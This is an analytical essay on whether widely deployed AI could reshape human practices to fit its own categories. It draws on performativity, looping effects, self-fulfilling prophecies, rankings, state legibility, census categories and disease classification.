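# Could widely deployed AI reshape human practices to fit its own categories?

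## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence systems sort what they receive into categories. A speech recogniser assigns each stretch of sound to a word, and a hiring tool classes each application as strong or weak. People who depend on the outcome sometimes change what they do so that the system will handle it properly. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people in four parts of the United States, all speakers of dialects that voice software handles poorly. One speaker in Atlanta said, "I have learned to adjust my dialect for voice recognition systems." When asked what they did after a failure, 129 of the respondents were offered the answer "change words or phrases", and 77 chose it.

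One changed phrase does little harm. The larger worry is that many people, and the institutions they work in, will make such adjustments for years. Developers then use data on their behaviour to build and test the next system. If that behaviour has come to fit the system's categories, the data will make those categories look correct, even to an honest engineer who checks.

The idea is older than chatbots. In 1994, Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture* described how applied computing reorganises human activities so that computers can track them in real time. Related ideas in social theory include looping effects, in which people change in response to how others classify them and the classification then changes too, and legibility, the arrangement of people and things so that a distant administrator can read and count them. Widely used AI mainly adds reach. A few models now serve very large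 populations, so any pressure they exert pushes many people the same way at once.

### Where a model's categories sit

A category scheme, or ontology, is the set of kinds into which a system sorts things. A practice is a shared, regular way of doing something, such as applying for jobs or diagnosing illness. The claim is that a model's category scheme can reshape human practices. How it might do so depends on where in the model the categories are.

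Some of an AI's categories are labels that somebody wrote down. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses the example of a hospital model that marks patients as "high-risk", meaning likely to return soon after discharge. Staff can read that label, look up its definition and argue about the threshold.

Other categories exist only inside the model. In training, a model learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently, even if nobody has named the difference. Researchers often have to infer such categories from behaviour. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven language models (the systems behind chatbots) write cover letters for the same candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs, and had nine of the models score the results. The scoring models agreed to a fair extent on which models wrote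 the best letters. The team traced the preference to stylistic cues, including readability and similarity in meaning to the job advertisement. Applicants cannot look up this preference in any document. The evidence is indirect because the audit measured scores and text, not the models' internal workings.

A category scheme also shows in the headings, terms and distinctions a model uses when the user has not asked for particular ones. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call the range of wordings that models propose the "candidate space", and point out that people cannot pick up a wording from a model that never proposes it. In their illustration, teachers accept a model's phrasing for assessment criteria, reuse it across classes and write it into a marking rubric. A student who writes differently may then lose marks. They do not claim that any school has done this.

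People can aim for or dispute a category that is written down as a label, but they have to guess at one that exists as a learned preference. With default wording, there may be no test to pass, as when a teacher in a hurry uses the phrase on the screen.

### The four links

The claim is a chain, and every link has to hold:

1. The model's categories differ from those of the people it serves.
2. Deployment gives people a reason or a habit to conform.
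3. Conforming behaviour produces data that confirm the categories.
4. The earlier practice becomes costly to recover.

Someone who gives each of the four links a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 24 per cent chance. The chain may also hold in one line of work and fail in another, so a single figure for all of AI would mean little.

For the claim to hold, a model's categories must differ from those of the people who use it, such as nurses or recruiters. If they were the same, the model's spread would not change how those people work. Evidence of a difference would be cases that the model's own users keep apart and the model merges, or the reverse. Close agreement between the model and those users on hard cases would be evidence against a difference. Agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with users. In the hiring audit,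 the nine evaluators ranked candidates almost identically, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), and they mostly reproduced the intended split between strong and middling candidates. But Pagan and colleagues had made that split by computing how similar each CV was to the job description, so it remains unclear whether a human recruiter would have ranked the candidates the same way.

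**A reason or a habit.** The audit does find a modest motive here. When evaluators could see the CV as well as the letter, the most favoured writing model's advantage fell by nearly three quarters. Even then, in the most adverse pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 well-matched candidates lost out because of the model that had written their letter. People also conform to filters they have only guessed at. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who ran advertisements through word-cloud generators and copied the key terms into their CVs, and one who had asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for.

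The best evidence against this link is that 107 of the 215 dialect speakers said they stopped using the technology when it failed, and 89 of the 129 who had the option said they did the task by hand. Respondents could choose several answers, so some presumably adjusted on some days and gave up on others. But people who leave also stop producing data, and Fybish and Susnjak describe feedback loops in which a group's share of the data shrinks with each round of training until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from it. The remaining data then come disproportionately from those who conformed.

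A prediction or label is self-fulfilling if publishing or using it makes it truer, and self-negating if that makes it less true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

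The effect in both examples is hard to measure. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used the records of two million Netflix users to estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. They then compared users who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who do not. Tastes that the first group already had accounted for 51.3 per cent of the difference in viewing. Another 6.8 per cent came from exposure alone, which would have worked on anybody, and 41.9 per cent came from the extra response of the users the system had picked out. About half of the difference would therefore have existed without the recommendation, and a log of successful recommendations does not record which half a given click belongs to.

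*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with a rising share of drivers following a navigation service. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14 per cent fewer road segments. In heavy traffic in Rome, several services raised carbon dioxide emissions above the level without navigation once enough drivers followed them. A prediction can evidently become wrong because people act on it and still leave their practice more uniform than before.

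Evidence for this third link would be a model whose fit improves after deployment among people exposed to its predictions, but not in a comparison group from which the operator withholds them. Data that drift away from the categories would count against it. Good fit alone is weak evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a stable state in which the data that follow a model's deployment give no reason to change the model, although a better one may exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the stronger claim that predictions can match outcomes exactly and explain none of the variation in them. For example, if a lender rates every applicant a 30 per cent risk and sets terms so harsh that 30 per cent of every group default, its forecast is accurate but useless for telling one borrower from another.

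**Difficulty of going back.** Even if all of this happened, people might still be able to go back whenever they liked, so the claim also requires that going back be hard. Some people never give up their old practice. A Gulf Coast speaker told Liang and Wassink, of talking to a phone, "I put on my white voice when I use it", which implies that the speaker uses another voice the rest of the day. Anyone who keeps both practices loses time and perhaps dignity, but can drop the accommodation at once.

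We could test this link by removing the system. If people still wrote or diagnosed in its terms a year later, and retraining staff and rewriting forms would be expensive, that would be lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it has become very hard or because nothing in it prompts a change. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest three signs to look for sooner, though they know of no systematic evidence for any of them yet: people begin to correct departures from the machine-derived form, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or rubrics.

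Each of these tests needs a baseline, because practices change without AI too. Liapis and Panagopoulos define the machine-attributable part of a change in language as the difference between what now circulates and what would have circulated if nobody had taken up machine-generated material. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers estimate it from earlier trends or from comparable groups that adopted the tools later or less. If a model only repeats wording already in use, people may come to rely on it to keep that wording in use, but this method would miss their reliance because the wording's frequency doesn't change. Only records of where the text came from would reveal it.

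### What the claim is easy to confuse with

If AI reshaped people's categories, it would change which questions they ask, whereas persuasion changes what they believe about a question. For example, two recruiters can disagree about whether an applicant has "leadership potential" when both got the idea of assessing it from the same software. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of a language model configured to favour one side of a debate, and the attitudes they reported afterwards shifted. That effect is serious, but it is persuasion, because the question under debate stayed the same.

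Gaming a measure can leave the practice as it was. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to get the "high-risk" label and the follow-up care that comes with it. Neither the illness nor the way the ward treats it changes. Job applicants do something similar. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviews, nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately working certain keywords into their answers. Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, covers much of this behaviour, but not everything that happens when a model's predictions change the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such cases, warns against treating the field as Goodhart's law repackaged. A workable test is what people do when no machine is involved. The practice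 has changed if candidates carry the keyword-heavy style into interviews with a human, or if careers advisers start to teach it as good interviewing.

Model collapse is a fault in models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. Rare cases vanish first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. The threat to real systems depends on what developers do with human data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers and argued that many prominent predictions assume developers delete all earlier data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error levels off when synthetic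 data accumulate alongside real data. Xie and Hu's review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), lists keeping enough real data in the training set among the remedies.

Fresh human data work less well as a remedy for the change at issue here, because they help only if they record something the model has not already influenced. People who have conformed to a model will produce genuine human data that fit it. The model may then perform better on human data without retraining, whereas a collapsing model performs worse.

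People may also adopt a machine's category because it is better. If doctors adopt a model's new subtype of a disease, and patients treated accordingly recover more often, the doctors have learned something. We can't tell this case from the worrying one by how widely the category is used, since everybody ends up using it in both. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish between accepting a formulation because it is apt and accepting it because it is available. To find out which has happened, one could offer both the old and new categories to people who lose nothing by choosing either, and compare how well each serves a purpose that people had before the model arrived, such as keeping patients alive.

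## How can a classification make itself true?

In the third link, people conform to the categories and so produce data that confirm them. This link has the longest history of the four. Sociologists and philosophers described versions of it decades before anyone trained a language model, and they still disagree about how often it happens.

### The bank run

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent, but whose depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and start to withdraw their money. Each withdrawal gives the next depositor a better reason to withdraw, and since no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, the rumour soon becomes true.

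Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the account true. For example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money, forcing the bank to close. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the closure as proof that they were right all along.

Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. After the First World War, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Because so many other jobs were closed to them, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. Black strikebreaking later virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers, which is close to a test of whether exclusion had caused it.

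Later research gives less support to Merton's bank example. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical work on American bank runs and found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. But in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed in their finances from those that survived. Merton's evidence was that bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year after the government began to insure deposits. That fall is consistent with runs having destroyed solvent banks, but also with weak banks having failed because of their finances, since other banking laws were introduced too and about nine thousand suspensions had already taken place.

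Biggs keeps the idea but defines it more strictly. The outcome must depend on what the believer believed, and at least some of those involved must misread the cause, thinking that the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but none of them thinks that the left is the naturally correct side, so this is only a convention. An engineer who takes people's adapted behaviour as proof that a model's categories were right from the start would be misreading the cause in this way.

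Schools offer better evidence than banks, and the effects there are mostly modest. In a series of experiments, researchers persuaded teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils had special promise. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 per cent of those pupils later scored above the median of the comparison group on an IQ test. Statistical work on schools in Michigan found a much larger effect for African American students, for whom moving from a teacher's lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise from a C to a B+. But Biggs also reports that teachers' expectations usually matched pupils' earlier performance, and that the effects faded in later years. So a false label can make itself true, but how often this happens depends on how many labels are false to begin with.

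### Making up people

In Merton's story, the label stays the same while the world changes to match it. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied cases in which both change, and coined the term "looping effect" for them. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, breaks the effect into five interacting elements: the classification, the people classified, the institutions, the experts and what is taken to be knowledge about the people. The first example he worked on was multiple personality.

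Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality in patients who behaved as though several persons shared one body. Institutions grew up around the diagnosis, including clinics, an international society and weekend courses for therapists, and afternoon talk shows also played a part. Experts taught that early sexual abuse caused the condition and that 5 per cent of the population had it. More and more unhappy people came forward with the expected symptoms, and then with stranger ones. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Therapists added the higher number to the standard description and began to draw out further personalities as part of the treatment, while patients who had learned the supposed cause recovered memories of abuse. In 1983 Hacking said confidently that there could never be "split bars", where people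 with the diagnosis would meet as gay people do in gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, which extends Hacking's idea to chatbots and recommender systems, recounts how recorded cases of multiple personality disorder fell sharply after American psychiatrists redefined it as dissociative identity disorder in 1994. Clinicians stopped expecting patients to show several distinct personalities, and, as Hacking observes, patients stopped showing them.

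Hacking thinks that people who disagree about whether the psychiatrists invented an illness or noticed one can still agree on a more limited claim. In 1955 nobody could live as a "multiple", understand themselves as one or have family and employers treat them as one, but in 1985 people could. He says the same of high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that people with those traits existed long before the name. The autism case matters for AI because it means that a category can describe people accurately and still change them, so showing that a model's categories are accurate would not show that they had no effect on how people live.

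Hacking at first claimed more than this. He held that "human kinds" respond to being classified and that natural kinds do not. In 2004 the philosopher Rachel Cooper disputed that the two are fundamentally distinct. Hacking responded by giving up the distinction, arguing that nobody can define either class clearly enough to say whether they differ. He still held that people and their labels interact. But without a special class of kinds, there is no rule for predicting which labels will loop, so someone has to trace the institutions and experts in each case, including the census offices that classify whole populations.

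Labelled people can resist their classification. Hacking's *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, lists resistance among the forces that shape a kind of person, which answers another objection, that the account treats labelled people as passive. Doctors medicalised homosexuality in the late nineteenth century, and gay pride and the movements before it gave homosexuals back control of the classification. Some autistic people talk of a liberation front. Experts also resist each other. When a new patient told one Ontario doctor that she had multiple personality, he asked to see her health insurance card and said that he was treating the person named on it and nobody else.

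People can successfully resist a classification only if others take their objections seriously. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) argues that people who form attachments to chatbots often don't get this hearing. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, many users protested that they had lost something that mattered to them, and commentators treated the protests as further signs of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann do not measure how often this happens, and some of those users may well have been dependent. But once experts count denial as a symptom, nothing a labelled person says can count against the label.

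### A formula on the trading floor

The most closely studied case concerns prices. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked whether economics helps to make the markets it describes, an idea sociologists call performativity. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) distinguishes three grades. Performativity is generic if people in the economy use a theory at all, and effective if their use of it changes what happens. The third grade, named "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, is the only one in which a classification makes itself true, because people's use of the theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it.

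MacKenzie's test case is the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, with important help from Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a given date. The formula can be written as

C = f(S, K, T, r, σ)

where C is the price of the option, S the current share price, K the strike price, T the time left, r the interest rate and σ the volatility, meaning how much the share price will fluctuate. Black and Scholes reasoned that a trader could combine the option with a constantly adjusted holding of shares and cash so that gains and losses cancelled out. A holding without risk must earn the ordinary riskless rate of interest, since otherwise traders could make free money, and this requirement fixes C. The argument assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can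 freely sell borrowed shares and that share prices never jump.

A trader can look up every input except σ. The trader can also run the formula backwards, by putting in the option's market price and solving for σ. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same σ, whatever their strike price, so a graph of σ against strike price should be a flat line.

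Early option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well. Black and Scholes tested it on a broker's diaries from 1966 to 1969 and found systematic mispricing, generally in favour of those who sold options. In *Is Economics Performative?*, MacKenzie quotes Mathew Gladstein, whose firm had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in April 1973. On the first day, Gladstein found call options trading 30 to 40 per cent above those prices and rang Scholes to say, "Your model is a joke." Scholes conferred with Merton and told Gladstein that the model was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with.

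Traders on the floor had no time for calculations, so Black sold them printed sheets of prices to check between deals. They often used the sheets for "spreading", which meant buying an option that was cheap according to the formula and selling an expensive one on the same share. The sheets also gave each option's delta, the rate at which its price moves with the share price, so traders could balance the two sides. If a January option had a delta of 15 and an April option a delta of 30, two January contracts offset one April contract.

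The formula also affected traders who did not trust it. Sellers who thought its prices too low had to match them or lose business to sellers who trusted the formula. The firms that guaranteed traders' debts could use deltas to judge each trader's risk, so even sceptics had a reason to consult the sheets.

The fit improved quickly. Using Chicago prices from August 1976 to August 1978, the economist Mark Rubinstein found typical deviations from the flat line of about 2 per cent. For options on share indices in the 1980s, the figure was about 1 per cent. On 19 October 1987 the American stock market crashed, and futures on the main index fell 29 per cent. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The flat line disappeared from later data and had not returned when MacKenzie was writing some twenty years later.

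Part of the reason is that traders had learned that prices can jump. MacKenzie argues that the new pattern is too pronounced for that to be the whole explanation, and reads it partly as the market's defence against another collapse. He also suspects that the formula helped to cause the crash. Fund managers had been using option theory for "portfolio insurance", which meant selling as prices fell to limit their losses. When many of them sell at once, they drive prices down further. Nobody has been able to prove or rule out that this made the crash worse. If it did, the formula would be an example of what MacKenzie and Bamford describe in *Counterperformativity*, a model whose use undermines its own assumptions.

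The obvious objection is that prices converged on the formula because it was correct. Maki's *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* quotes a version of this objection, which says that such formulas describe behaviour without changing it, just as Newton's laws describe falling apples. MacKenzie replies that if the formula had captured the only stable way to price options, the market could not have settled into a different and lasting pattern after 1987.

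This reply shows that the flat line was not inevitable, but not that the formula produced it. Trading became much cheaper after New York abolished fixed commissions in 1975, and index futures later made the assumptions about borrowing and selling more realistic. MacKenzie grants that the formula did little to cause most of these changes, and *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) credits both the changing market and the traders' use of the theory. The best evidence that the traders contributed is that spreaders made money from the same deviations that Rubinstein measured, so their trades would have tended to flatten his line. MacKenzie calls this evidence circumstantial, and there was no second exchange without the formula to compare.

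He also denies that any formula would have worked if important people had backed it. Traders would soon have exploited one that allowed risk-free profits. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of what people do, so it is too easy to show that people "perform" a theory in some sense. The same caution applies to AI. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, claim at least effective performativity for deployed machine-learning systems. Their example is a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases get attention. They are probably right, but using a score can change which witnesses the office interviews without making the score more accurate. The worry about AI depends on the stronger effect, where using the score does make it more accurate.

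### Law-school rankings

Nobody can profit from a misranked law school in a way that corrects its rank, as traders can with a mispriced option. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings had affected American law schools, mainly through more than a hundred long interviews with deans, other administrators and teaching staff.

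The ranking formula rewarded high scores on the law-school admission test, so schools gave the test more weight in admissions and moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, sometimes at the expense of those in need. They also spent more on glossy brochures, partly to impress the academics and lawyers who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. To improve the figures they reported, some schools put students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not then count, and some briefly hired their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

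The reporting tricks are gaming and barely change the education. The changes in admissions and scholarships affect who studies where. They also help make the ranking true, since applicants treat small differences in rank as real and the strongest applicants choose the higher-ranked school, which then has better students to report. Survey respondents who know little about a distant school can fall back on its last published rank. A defender of the ranking could say that applicants deserve the information and that the better schools would have drawn the better students anyway. Interviews can't show how much of the gap between schools the ranking created, because almost every school was ranked. They are better evidence of how schools made decisions, and deans who disliked the ranking still described planning around it. Some people go further and adopt a measure as their own goal, which philosophers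 call value capture.

### When a label confirms itself and when it backfires

A label can make itself true only if somebody acts on it before the evidence is available. Biggs finds this most likely when the labeller has power or recognised expertise, when waiting is worse than making a mistake, or when somebody gains from spreading the belief. Hiring software often meets the first two conditions. An employer can turn people away without explanation, and it sees little of what it loses by rejecting a good candidate.

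The action must then make the person or thing fit the label. Belief can be enough, as in a study Biggs cites in which an ultrasound machine relieved muscle pain equally well when it was switched off. But the person labelled need not believe the label. A pupil who thinks the teacher is wrong about her still learns less from easier work.

Whether a label makes itself true also depends on whether people can discover its errors. In an online experiment that Biggs describes, researchers reversed a chart of song downloads, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Listeners flocked to the worst songs, but over time the very best ones climbed back, because people could still play them and judge for themselves. Employers lack this check when they reject an applicant, because they never see how that person would have worked.

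Labels undermine themselves when acting on them changes the conditions they relied on, as portfolio insurance may have done, when the people labelled have the means and standing to refuse, or when somebody can profit from the pattern they describe. For example, economists once found that shares in small companies earned more than shares in large ones. Investors then bought small companies, among them the economist who proposed the "efficient-market hypothesis", the theory that prices already reflect all relevant information. The difference disappeared from later data, because these trades had made the finding false and brought the market closer to the theory. Similarly, people's responses to a model's individual predictions could make those predictions fail while bringing the world closer to the model's categories. An audit that checked only the predictions would miss this change.

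## What happened when states and professions imposed standard categories?

Governments, unlike a magazine that ranks law schools, can order institutions to change. They have also sorted people, land and trees for so long that we can see effects that took generations to appear. The best-known account is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. It is about legibility, or how easily a state can survey what it governs. In 1686, for example, the Marquis de Vauban recommended a yearly census to Louis XIV so that the king could review the condition of his whole realm in an hour without leaving his office.

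### The forest that came to match its tables

Scott's main example is the scientific forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Rulers there valued forests mainly for the income from timber and firewood. Peasants also took fodder and thatch from the leaves, hop poles from the branches and medicines from the bark, and they grazed animals under the trees. These uses brought in no revenue, so officials mostly ignored them.

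The officials were running short of wood. They had been dividing each forest into roughly equal plots and cutting one a year, on the assumption that equal plots would yield equal amounts of wood, but the yields differed. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead surveyed a sample plot and counted its trees. His assistants walked through it side by side, marking every tree with a nail whose colour showed which of five sizes it was. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the number of trees of each size. From the sample, foresters could estimate the timber and revenue of the whole forest. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, would hold at each size, and checked the answers against real trees. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate stock, growth and yield.

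So far the foresters had only described the forest, and they had described it well for their purpose. Then they began to plant forests that would be easier to count. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows over large areas. Scott quotes the historian Henry Lowood, who wrote that such forests "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality". The Normalbaum, or standard tree, had been an average of very different trees, and now it was a fair description of nearly every tree in the new forests. The foresters' tables would have fit these forests very well, but much of that fit came from the way the forests were planted.

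The new forests were also profitable. Norway spruce grew fast and sold well, and the first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, reversed the decline in the wood supply. Foresters had planted spruce to revive exhausted mixed woodland, but the profits were so high that few went back to mixed forest. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the mixed forest had provided. Other countries copied the German method, and by the end of the nineteenth century it dominated the profession.

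The second crop grew much less well. A specialist whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce, and said the damage took about a century to show clearly. The first spruces had apparently lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and foresters had removed much of what renewed that soil when they cleared dead wood and underbrush. Trees of the same species and age were also more likely to fall to the same storm or pest. Foresters then tried to replace the missing parts one at a time. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after transplanted ant colonies, but the trees were still all conifers of one species. The foresters' tables had no column for soil, so measuring timber more accurately would not have given them any warning.

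Scott presents the forest as a parable, but it is weak evidence about people because trees do not respond to being classified, so the foresters had to make all the changes themselves. The foresters were also less rigid in practice than their manuals, and Scott grants that fires, storms and peasants' continued grazing kept any real forest from matching the plan.

### Surnames, fields and windows

States also imposed standard categories on people and land. A Welshman might give his name in court as a string of fathers and grandfathers, which identified him to his neighbours but was of little use to a distant tax collector. Officials therefore pressed people to take fixed surnames. At first these surnames existed mainly on paper, but families passed them on, and after a few generations family members did share a surname.

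Land surveys worked similarly. Villagers might describe a field by the number of cows it could feed, and several households might have rights to the same ground in different seasons. A tax map needed each plot to have one owner and an area in standard units. Where the law recognised only the owner on the map, the other rights lapsed, and the map became a correct description of who held the land.

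A measure can also become less accurate as it reshapes a practice. Scott recounts that French officials once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which roughly indicated a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which made the count a worse guide to size and harmed rural health for more than a century.

### Caste in the Indian census

When people are classified, they can take part in the change. The most disputed case is the British census of India. Most Indians belong to one of several thousand *jatis*, groups whose members usually marry one another. Sanskrit texts describe a simpler scheme of four ranked *varnas*, from priests down to farmers and craftsmen. Groups seeking higher status had long tried to claim a higher varna.

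In 1901 the census superintendent, H. H. Risley, told provincial officials to list castes by social rank. *The Origins of Identity Politics* (Lee 2015) describes what followed. In Bengal, some of the committees that officials consulted could not agree on an order. Caste associations sent petitions demanding more honourable names, with histories to support them. Officials stopped ranking castes after 1901, but the number of petitions kept rising and peaked in 1931, when one official complained of a "pestiferous deluge of representations". Officials accepted almost no claim in full, but eventually agreed to print both the existing name and the requested one, with one of them in parentheses.

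The organisations behind the petitions mattered more than the petitions themselves. A census official wrote in 1921 that castes often formed associations purely to press such claims. Many associations also paid for scholarships, published journals and helped members find spouses, which meant deciding who counted as a member. O'Hanlon (2017), in *Caste, state, and society*, credits the historians David Washbrook and Christopher Baker with showing early on that the census, new means of communication and reserved government posts encouraged such associations. The associations brought together sub-castes that had previously insisted on their differences.

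Historians disagree about how much of this the census caused. A book extract on the Indian news site ThePrint calls British classification by caste "a perfect example of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Merton's sense, and says that court records and travellers' accounts from before British rule hardly mention caste. A historian of precolonial India replies in The Wire that colonial rule had complex effects on caste but did not create it. The older records do include counts by caste. *Cents, Sense, Census* (Peabody, 2001) describes how a minister of the kingdom of Marwar had households counted by caste between 1658 and 1664, and how his survey helped shape the region's first colonial census in 1835. O'Hanlon adds that successful Rajput families under the Mughals were already trying to turn an open military status into a closed lineage, and that few scholars now believe the British simply invented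 caste. *Numbers as a means to power* (Singh, 2022) disputes even the weaker claim that the censuses hardened caste divisions.

Lee's figures also suggest that the census alone does not explain the petitions. Every caste faced the same officials and forms, but petitions were most common among castes with middling literacy. Lee argues that the poorest castes had too few educated members to run a campaign, and that leaders of the best-educated castes could win office without appealing to caste.

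A land law in Punjab provides the clearest evidence that an official category changed what people reported. From 1901, members of castes that the government listed as "agricultural" could sell or mortgage land only to one another, which almost shut everyone else out of the market. Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, followed 86 caste groups through the censuses from 1881 to 1921. He compared the growth of listed and unlisted castes before and after the law, using neighbouring princely states, where the law did not apply, as a check. Within twenty years, about 7.5 per cent of the people with a reason to change their recorded caste had done so. The effect was stronger in districts where listed castes also qualified for other benefits.

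The effect is real but modest for such a strong incentive, perhaps because neighbours knew each other's caste and officials looked out for false claims. Cassan's data also cannot show whether these people came to think of themselves as members of the new caste or only said so to the clerk. The Indian evidence suggests that official categories drew people into larger and better organised groups, especially once land or jobs depended on those categories, but that the census did not create caste.

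### How Americans became "Hispanic"

In the United States, some of the people classed as Hispanic asked for the category. *Making Hispanics*, by the sociologist G. Cristina Mora, traces it to activists, government officials and media executives in the 1970s and 1980s. Before then, people of Latin American origin usually identified with a nationality and a part of the country, such as Mexican Americans in Texas. Reports on the 1960 census grouped immigrants from Latin America with white Americans. Mora told WNYC Studios that in 1970 the recommended answer for a Mexican American born in San Antonio was "White". The US Commission on Civil Rights called the 1970 count of Spanish speakers "confusing and disastrous". Without a reliable count, advocates found it hard to argue for more federal aid.

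Activists lobbied the Census Bureau for one broad national category. Spanish-language broadcasters wanted it too, because they could then sell advertisers a single large Hispanic audience instead of separate Mexican, Cuban and Puerto Rican ones, according to The Dish's *The History Of "Hispanic"* (2014). From 1980 the census form had a question on Hispanic origin, separate from the one on race. The network that later became Univision ran advertisements urging "Hispanics" to fill in the form, including one with Big Bird from *Sesame Street*, according to Latino USA (2014). The network therefore helped to produce the count of a category it gained from.

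The boundary of the Hispanic category was partly a matter of choice. It took in Dominicans but left out Haitians, who speak French and Creole, and Brazilians, who speak Portuguese. Mora argues that institutions had to build a Hispanic identity, while others think a common language made it natural. The label has changed how broadcasters and government agencies divide up the population, but it has had less effect on what people call themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2012, 51 per cent of Hispanic adults said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and only 24 per cent used "Hispanic" or "Latino". Census tables don't show how strongly people identify with the label, because someone who ticks the box reluctantly counts the same as someone who is proud of it.

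### Who makes the cases fit

Professions also impose categories, and someone has to fit each case into them. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied this work in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), including how it is done for the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that doctors and statisticians use to record illnesses and causes of death. If an elderly patient dies with a weak heart, diabetes and pneumonia, the doctor who signs the certificate has to choose an underlying cause, and a coder turns the doctor's words into a code. By the time a statistician sees the death, it fits the scheme neatly. Cases that fit nowhere else go under headings such as "other", and the totals don't show what those cases had in common.

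This matters for the third link in the argument about AI, in which data come to confirm a system's categories. Data can fit a scheme because people have changed their behaviour, or because clerks have quietly removed evidence against it. In the second case, the record has changed but the practice may be much the same as before.

People sometimes have to fit their lives to an official category. Under apartheid, South African officials assigned everyone a race, which determined where people could live and whom they could marry. Officials even put some close relatives in different groups. Bowker and Star use the term "torque" for the strain on people whose official category conflicts with how they live.

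Some nurses wanted their work to be classified. Much of it was missing from hospital records, so administrators could easily undervalue it. A group at the University of Iowa drew up a standard list of nursing tasks, including the use of humour with patients. The list could help nurses defend their work and compare it between hospitals. It could also help managers monitor them, so its designers had to decide how much detail to leave out.

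### What standards made possible

People gained a great deal from common categories. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's first study of smoking and lung cancer, published in 1950, began with official death records for England and Wales. Yearly deaths recorded as lung cancer had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, an increase no single doctor could have seen. Some doctors suspected that diagnosis had simply improved, which is a reasonable doubt about any records that depend on how people apply a label over time. Doll and Hill answered the question about smoking by comparing patients who had lung cancer with patients who did not.

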